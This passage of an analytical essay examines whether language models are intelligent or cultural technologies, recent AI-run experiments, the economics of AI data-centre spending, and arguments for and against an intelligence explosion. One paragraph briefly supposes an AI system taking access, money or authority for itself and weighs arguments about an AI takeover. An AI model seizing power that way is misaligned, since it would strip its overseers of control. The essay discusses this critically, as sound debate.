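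Evans and colleagues go further and propose institutions in which AI systems hold defined roles, just as a court needs a judge and a jury regardless of who fills those roles. A labour ministry could use one system to check whether a company's hiring software discriminates. This would help only if the two systems made different mistakes, which is doubtful if both run on the same model.

### Models that run experiments

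The *Science* essay describes models that "simply sample and generate text and images". That description was already incomplete in March 2025, and Cowen told Gopnik in October that it left out models trained to reason. She replied that these models reproduce patterns of reasoning that people have written down. She said she would be impressed by a model that designed experiments and discovered something about the world that nobody around it knew.

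A few months later, GPT-5 did something close to that. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected the model to a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of chemicals and cell contents, without living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost per gram to 40 percent below the best earlier result. People had never tried some of the successful mixtures in that kind of setup.

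GPT-5 passed Gopnik's test as worded, because no catalogue contained the answer and the model changed its plans when the measurements came in. But people had chosen the goal, the protein and the equipment, and they still had to help with the laboratory work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates choosing among possible experiments from inventing a new kind of experiment or measurement, which is much harder. Gopnik describes her son at two with a spoon and an avocado. Nobody had told him what to find out, but he banged the avocado, turned it over and tried all sorts of things that did nothing to get it into his mouth.

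More recent systems choose some of their own questions. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that uses language models to identify questions about yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) warns that evidence for the whole cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a measurement can show that a mixture worked without showing that the model's explanation is right.

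The clearest evidence of a remaining weakness comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and firmly rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When they asked other AI systems for criticism, those systems identified many of the real problems, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

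That is a failure to revise beliefs, as Farrell and colleagues would predict. But the sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew AI had written the papers. The study used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both have stronger successors.

### Is a model still a kind of catalogue?

Shalizi's comparison depends on how developers train a model. He describes language models as fitted to reproduce the distribution of their training text, which is accurate only until reinforcement learning begins. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a model trained further in this way as a policy, meaning a learned way of choosing actions in an environment. Shalizi himself says in a footnote that one could deliberately train a model on a target other than the distribution of its text, and that the possibilities are huge.

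The mathematical discoveries of 2026 and the games with unknown rules are hard to fit into the comparison with a catalogue. A catalogue can lead a reader to every published idea about a conjecture, but it can't prove the conjecture. A model that works out a new game's rules by acting, and drops guesses that turn out to be wrong, is doing on a small scale what Farrell and colleagues said only people and other animals could do. "No more than a catalogue" therefore no longer describes the best systems well, though it still suits a chatbot that writes a cover letter, and it suits some discoveries. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that about 950 agents had searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The discovery is controversial, according to *Anthropic’s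 ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), and nobody knows what the system does. But the sequences were already on record, and Farrell and colleagues had expected models to find patterns in such records that no person would notice.

The four now emphasize different things. Farrell and Shalizi still reject talk of a coming singularity. Evans and his new co-authors write that an intelligence explosion is "already here", by which they mean societies of people and AI agents rather than one giant mind. They still describe the models as a product of accumulated human culture, which they see as compatible with intelligence.

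A schoolteacher has a mind and also passes on a culture, so evidence that a model can think wouldn't show that it isn't a cultural technology. Most of the predicted effects on society don't depend on whether models can think. A newspaper loses a reader to a model's summary whether or not the model understood the article. If a few companies own the models, the models' ability to make discoveries would give those companies more power. The exception is the prediction about running out of human text, which would be weaker if models can think, at least in fields where a proof checker or a laboratory can supply new facts.

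Farrell and Shalizi's point about lost detail also applies to minds, since human officials simplify and overlook things too. But a country has thousands of officials who overlook different things, so when one turns someone away, that person can sometimes find another who listens. If every office used the same model, the second office would probably make the same mistake as the first.

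## What happens to the investment if the models fall short?

Investors in AI could lose heavily even if the models are very useful. Johannes Gutenberg's press changed Europe, but he lost much of his equipment to the man who had lent him the money for it. Returns on AI depend partly on how general the models become, because technology companies are building capacity for far more paid work than the models do now.

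### Spending and revenue in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on capital projects, mostly data centres and the chips inside them, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon plans to spend the most, $220 billion. In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

These four companies and Oracle have also signed contracts for more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that haven't started, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The total includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as on Meta's consumer hardware. But it leaves out existing leases and debt, according to IT之家's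 *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same count. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta are among the most profitable companies in history, yet both now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in.

The two leading AI developers have much smaller revenues. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, but an adjusted profit of 15 percent of revenue, excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes another $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

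These revenues aren't directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. So OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects a recent short period over a whole year, is about $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by something like Anthropic's. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through November and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal projections.

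In an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, asks how much the companies would have to sell to cover their spending and justify valuations above $1 trillion. He thinks that arguing about annualised revenue avoids this more basic question.

### What one year's spending has to earn

For a rough estimate, suppose that $600 billion of the four companies' 2026 spending is for AI, with two thirds going to chips and other equipment that last five years and one third to buildings and power connections that last twenty. Suppose also that investors want a return of 10 percent a year, and that half of what customers pay is left to cover this investment after electricity, staff, research and marketing.

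The hardware then works like a mortgage, with equal yearly payments that return the money with interest:

payment = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here I is the sum invested, r is the return and n is the number of years. The equipment needs $106 billion a year and the buildings need $23 billion, for a total of $129 billion. Since only half of revenue is available for this, customers have to pay about $258 billion a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

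| Assumption | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| As above | $258 billion |
| Equipment lasts eight years | $197 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $369 billion |
| 30 percent of revenue is left for hardware | $430 billion |
| Investors get their money back with no return | $180 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in roughly $140 billion a year at their recent pace, counting partner sales in full, which is a little over half of what the first row requires. Other companies also sell AI services, and some of the return never appears as AI revenue, for example when Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements to show. One more doubling of revenue might therefore be enough to pay for the 2026 investment, if half of that revenue is left for the hardware. The developers' accounts don't show whether that much is left, because the developers rent much of their computing power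 and count the rent as a cost.

But the companies intend to keep spending after the first year. If they spend the same amount every year, by the fifth year customers will have to pay about $1.3 trillion a year to cover five years' worth of data centres.

To see what that means for the models, take Jones and Tonetti's estimate that all cognitive work earns about a third of GDP. In the United States that is roughly $10 trillion a year. Suppose that AI companies can charge a quarter of what their customers save on wages:

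| Share of American cognitive work that AI takes over | Savings a year | AI companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $100 billion | $25 billion |
| 5 percent | $500 billion | $125 billion |
| 10 percent | $1 trillion | $250 billion |
| 50 percent | $5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

Revenue from models that are just good tools could cover the spending in 2026. A system can take over a tenth of office work without being able to do everything an office worker does, and the companies also sell to consumers and to the rest of the world. Recovering five years of spending at this pace would be harder, because it would take revenue equal to a quarter of the savings from replacing half of all American office work. Foreign customers would reduce that share, perhaps by half. Even then, models would have to do a large part of many different jobs reliably enough that nobody has to check everything,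 and the best models so far have not met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

The quarter is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If competition cut it to a tenth, even models that did half of American office work would bring in only $500 billion.

### How a shortfall would spread

If revenue in 2028 were half of what the companies had planned for, share prices would probably fall first, since they depend on expected profits and can change in a day. Fears about spending already contributed to a $1 trillion fall in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, in October, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026) reports that companies in the broader Nasdaq composite lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November, though prices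 partly recovered. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that month, found that spillovers to other markets had been limited.

Falling share prices mostly hurt shareholders. Debt can spread the losses beyond them, and the companies are borrowing much more than before. The Bank expects the largest cloud and data-centre companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Pension funds and insurers buy such bonds because they are supposed to be safe.

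The largest companies could probably keep paying their bondholders out of advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. A separate company set up to own a single data centre has no such income. It borrows to build the data centre and leases it to a technology company, so the loan stays off the technology company's balance sheet. The technology company may also promise to cover part of the lender's losses. The Bank estimates, according to Morningstar, that the largest companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. Outsiders find it hard to tell who would bear a loss, and in a panic lenders may refuse to lend to anyone who might be affected.

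Long leases make a shortfall worse because the rent doesn't fall when revenue does. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing, which is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Long contracts are a sensible choice because computing power rented for short periods costs significantly more. The company attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to these short-term rentals, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the bill for them at $5 billion. But if customers leave, a ten-year contract is harder to end than a monthly rental. Anthropic's suppliers are also counting on the income from its commitments, and some have borrowed to build the capacity.

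The Bank calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a simple circular deal, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the developer later sells enough AI services, the deal will have been an ordinary way to finance growth. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment, and its past sales will have been a poor guide to demand.

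The damage could also reach people who never invested in AI. Investors who lose money on shares may have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their loans, and that would raise governments' borrowing costs. A fall in construction would reduce growth directly. The four companies' spending equals more than 2 percent of American GDP, so halving it would reduce demand by more than 1 percent of GDP, minus whatever they would have spent on imported chips and on buildings abroad.

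A crisis on the scale of 2008 seems unlikely if only the AI developers and some data-centre owners fail, because the biggest spenders have other large businesses and the Bank of England judges British banks resilient. The danger grows as lenders provide more of the money. In its 2025 report, the Bank expected outside finance, mostly debt, to pay for about half of an AI build-out that could cost more than $5 trillion over five years.

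### Railways, fibre and chips

During the railway mania of the 1840s, thousands of British investors bought shares in new lines, often paying a small deposit and promising the rest later. When companies asked for the remaining money, many had to sell. Railway shares lost roughly two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Over about the same period, the network grew from around 2,000 miles to 6,000, and trains ran on much of it for more than a century.

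Most of the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s went unused. Executives and officials often said that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, which implied more than a tenfold rise each year. It was really doubling about once a year. Engineers meanwhile learned to send many colours of light through a single fibre, so existing cables could carry far more. Global Crossing, which had built a network around the world, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and investors then agreed to buy a majority of it for $250 million. The new owners could charge low prices because they didn't have to repay the old loans, and cheap capacity later helped make online video possible.

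Demand for AI could likewise grow very quickly and still disappoint investors. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent in one quarter and 47 percent in the next, and a company that had planned for the faster rate would now have too many data centres. More efficient software could also add capacity, as the extra colours of light did for fibre, by letting existing chips serve more customers. In late 2026, though, Anthropic is paying extra for computing power at short notice, which suggests that capacity is scarce rather than sitting unused as fibre was in 2001.

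Chips left over from a crash would not stay useful for as long as fibre did. Fibre that went unused for ten years was still good when customers arrived. If new chips do twice as much work per unit of electricity every two years, a chip from 2026 would need nearly six times as much electricity as one from 2031 to do the same job, and might barely earn enough to cover its electricity bill. Whoever bought bankrupt companies' chips cheaply would have to find a use for them quickly.

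The buildings, substations and power lines would last, but in the break-even calculation they make up only a third of the spending. The trained models would last too, and anyone allowed to copy them could run them on newer chips. A glut of chips would at least end sooner than a glut of fibre, because most of the surplus would be obsolete within about five years if companies stopped buying.

### Intelligence and profit

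Spreadsheets and search engines made fortunes for their owners without understanding anything, and language models could do the same. But customers will pay much less if they have to check every answer.

Very capable models can also be a bad investment. Suppose a model does a task that costs a firm $100 in wages, and running the model costs $5. A company with the only such model could charge almost $100. If three companies have equally good models, they can undercut each other until the price is close to $5. The firm then keeps about $95, and the AI companies have almost nothing left to pay for training or for the next model, even if all three models improve.

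Prices are already falling. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. Its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, and the company kept its adjusted profit. Scarce computing power also limits competition for now, because a rival that is short of chips can't take on everyone else's customers. That protection will weaken once the new data centres open.

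Some AI companies may still keep their prices high. A business that has connected a model to its records and trained its staff to use it won't switch to save a few percent, and a developer that stays well ahead on difficult work can charge more for it. But DeepSeek's low price for solving ARC puzzles shows how cheap a task can become once several companies' models can do it. When that happens, most of the benefit goes to customers, and AI companies' revenue understates the technology's value to the economy.

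## Does the economic forecast depend on whether they are intelligent?

Whether investors get their money back depends on how much work the models take over and who keeps the savings, and neither depends on whether the models understand the work. It takes extra premises, some of them doubtful, to conclude that intelligent models would bring an intelligence explosion or that mere tools could not, though people often argue as if both conclusions followed directly.

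### If they are intelligent, does an explosion follow?

Good went straight from an ultraintelligent machine to an explosion. In 2010 Chalmers split the argument into steps, so that an opponent would have to say which one fails:

1. Before long, there will be a machine as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be one more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

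Each step has an exception for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. The argument could therefore be sound and still have no bearing on a ten-year growth forecast.

If Chen and colleagues are right, the human-level machine already exists. Whether people can get from there to a machine more intelligent than any human depends on how they built the first one. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't either, past a certain point, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and he has been right about language models so far, since developers keep getting better models from more computing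 power and more training.

The last step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it started. Economists similarly ask whether research labour grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

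Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is the example of Alan Turing. He thinks Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

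Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines could approach human intelligence. His objections are to the idea that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate:

- Sustained acceleration is so unusual that it needs very strong evidence. A famous 1960 model of world population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.
- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after allowing for inflation.
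- A single slow step, such as building a chip factory, can hold up the whole process.
- Physical limits get in the way. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips held 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

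The points about ideas and slow steps are sound, but economists' models of an explosion already include them and still do not settle whether one would happen. Thorstad also cites chess programs, whose ratings rose only steadily while their computing power grew exponentially. But Ord points out that such comparisons depend on the scale used.

Thorstad's strongest point is about the burden of proof, and it applies to the very ambitious claim that machines will quickly become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which most believers in an intelligence explosion would consider too slow. An economy could change enormously in that time. Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

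### Intelligence and power

In a 2017 essay, Chollet raised a different doubt, about how much extra intelligence would achieve. In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that at present the environment limits what people can do more than their brains do. A brilliant person born 20,000 years ago could not have invented the computer. On this view, a machine with a much better "brain" would soon be limited by the rest of the system until that improved too.

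Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that big gaps in cognitive ability bring big gaps in power over the environment. One of his examples is a machine from a later age that would astonish people who didn't know how the temperature of a gas relates to its pressure. They could study the design of an air conditioner, for example, without guessing that it would blow cold air.

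This example helps Chollet at least as much as Yudkowsky, because the people who didn't know about gases had the same kind of brain as the people who do, but lacked a few centuries of physics. Yudkowsky's other example, the gap between humans and chimpanzees, is better. A chimpanzee that grows up among people still doesn't learn physics, so brains matter too. But it took humans a very long time to use their better brains to build power stations. Language models start with much of what people have written, which should save them a lot of that time, though they would still have to wait for new experiments and new factories.

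In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment, and think forecasters should worry less about intelligence and more about power. People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better technology. AI can add to people's power in the same way. An AI system gets power of its own only if someone gives it access, money or authority, or if it takes them.

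Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people at some important tasks. Chess programs could because human limitations matter a great deal in chess. By contrast, they make the testable prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, where much of the outcome is chance, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The distinction between intelligence and power is a better argument against an AI takeover than against rapid growth. If a company follows an AI system's factory designs, its output rises even if the system has no power of its own. As an argument against rapid growth, the distinction is mostly the same as Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations will be slow to hand work over to AI.

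### If they are not intelligent, is an explosion ruled out?

One version of Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on intelligence. It assumes that systems with more of some ability can build systems with still more of it, and that other abilities people care about increase along with it. He suggests programming as an example of such an ability. Someone who thinks that language models understand nothing could accept both assumptions.

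Chalmers admits that the abilities might not improve together. Programming ability could improve explosively while the ability to solve scientific or social problems hardly changed. This would resemble the narrow explosion that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

An explosion could also come from a different kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, doubts that language models will ever transform the world. But in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he complains that people treat this doubt as proof that they have nothing to worry about. He thinks ten or twenty years is plenty of time for researchers to invent and refine methods that hardly exist today.

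Byrnes estimates that the brain does fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip, so he argues that with better algorithms, the hardware that trained GPT-4 would be more than enough to match it. He guesses that researchers will find those algorithms in 5 to 25 years. After that, he expects the new kind of AI to go from looking irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years, because it would need little computing power and little further engineering. If he is right, there would be almost no warning in economic statistics, and progress in language models would be of little use for predicting the date.

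The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that anyone is close to finding it, and neuroscientists have looked for decades. Byrnes's estimate of two years also depends on his belief that human intelligence has a fairly simple core. If it instead comes from many separate mechanisms that evolution adjusted one by one, researchers would probably have to rediscover each of them, and progress would be slower and easier to anticipate.

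In June 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he regretted the word "plateau". Each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the last, he says, but chess programs won't take over the world. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, they would be stuck at 50 percent. Language models may likewise keep getting better at some things while always lacking other essential abilities.

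This version of Byrnes's view is compatible with everything models achieved in 2026, which makes it harder to test. He doesn't publish much about what he thinks is missing, because he fears it would help someone build dangerous AI sooner. But he has said he expects that language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. That is a clear test, although a system could fail it and still automate a great deal of work.

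### How soon could a new kind of AI arrive?

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how soon AI might see another large advance, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, nine years ago, so he expects an equally large advance in about nine more years. Modern deep learning was a larger advance and is about sixteen years old, so the same rule suggests a wait of about sixteen years for another that large. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough of one of these sizes should expect a 25 percent chance that the breakthrough comes within three to five years.

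His arithmetic is right. Suppose that the present is a random moment between two breakthroughs and that *a* years have passed since the last one. The chance that the next comes within *t* years is then:

P = t / (a + t)

This equals one quarter when t is a third of a, which gives 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning. For other periods the rule gives:

| Within | An advance as big as the transformer | An advance as big as deep learning |
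|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 30 years | 77% | 65% |
| 80 years | 90% | 83% |

The same rule therefore also gives a 25 percent chance that the next advance as big as the transformer takes more than 27 years.

The result depends heavily on which past advance the forecast is counted from. Alexander's own list of landmarks also includes models that reason in steps, from 2024. Counting from 2024 would give a 25 percent chance of an equally large advance within eight months. The list also has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected the next landmark by about 1985.

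A more serious problem is that a breakthrough as big as the transformer might not be the one that AGI needs. If only half of such breakthroughs would lead to AGI, the 25 percent falls to about 12 percent, counting only the first one. Alexander thinks the rule is, if anything, too cautious, because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI will soon help them. He also expects AI companies to adopt a new method quickly, since they already have the computing power. That seems reasonable if the method runs well on existing chips, which nobody can know in advance.

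His argument refutes the claim that AGI must be decades away because it needs a new idea. But it is a weak forecast, because the rule uses almost no information about AI.

### What forecasters expect from capable AI

In their survey, Karger and colleagues also asked what more capable AI would do to growth. The 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", the forecasters with strong records, answered between October 2025 and February 2026. Everyone gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

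- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and it can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI works alongside people in many fields. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

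An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The other groups also considered rapid progress the least likely. In software, AI is already close to the description of moderate progress, since GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a week, though METR's measure requires success only half the time.

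The median forecasts for annual GDP growth were:

| Group | Around 2030 | Around 2030, if progress is rapid | Around 2050 | Around 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

None of these is close to explosive growth, but growth of 3.5 percent would make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. Their most common reason for modest forecasts was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought GDP could be lower if many people stopped working.

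The forecasts for 2050 look low for the world described in the rapid scenario. By then, robots able to work in any factory would have existed for about twenty years, and few of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti treat as weak links would still need a person. Growth of 3.5 percent would mean that laws, energy supplies or slow adoption had held back most of the gains for two decades. In this scenario, the median economist also expects 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 percent now. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on the past, because the survey displayed historical figures prominently. But the economists were far from certain, and their typical range for growth in 2050 under this scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent.

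### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

In 2025 Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, people with very different growth forecasts mostly agree about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, but disagree about whether AI will reach that level.

Karger and colleagues found the opposite. About 84 percent of the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2030 growth came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16 percent came from disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would produce. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3 percent.

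An invented example helps explain why that figure is so small. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent, but both expect growth of 3.3 percent if it happens and 2.3 percent if it doesn't. Their overall forecasts are 2.4 and 2.6 percent. If both instead expected 30 percent growth from rapid progress, their overall forecasts would be about 5 and 11 percent. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress can change forecasts much only if people expect such progress to raise growth a lot, and most of the economists surveyed don't.

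So Cunningham may still be right about the public argument between people who expect an explosion and people who don't. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have missed those with the most extreme expectations, and they limited the influence of forecasts above 10 percent on the calculation. Two people who imagined rapid progress may also have pictured different machines. If one imagined much better robots than the other, their forecasts would differ for that reason, but they would appear to disagree about economics.

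The survey's descriptions cover only what AI can do, how cheaply and how reliably, and it has no question about understanding. Searle and Chen could therefore accept all of the description of rapid progress and make the same growth forecast. Generality does matter, because much of the difference between slow and rapid progress is in how many kinds of work AI can do.

### Who holds which view?

People hold all four combinations of views about intelligence and an explosion, although some people fit only roughly. Chalmers, for example, wrote about machines in general, long before ChatGPT. Chollet, while at Google, argued on Mindscape's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* that language models would never be truly intelligent but other kinds of AI might be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no explosion and would rather not argue about intelligence, so they could go in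 either row. Chen and colleagues are missing because their case for general intelligence doesn't include a growth forecast.

| | Expect an explosion | Expect no explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models are intelligent, or could become so** | The AI Futures Project, in *AI 2027*; Chalmers, for machines in general | Thorstad, for the sake of argument; the median economist in the survey, if progress is rapid |
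| **Language models lack something essential** | Byrnes, from another kind of AI; probably Ruthenis, for the same reason | Chollet; Farrell and Shalizi |
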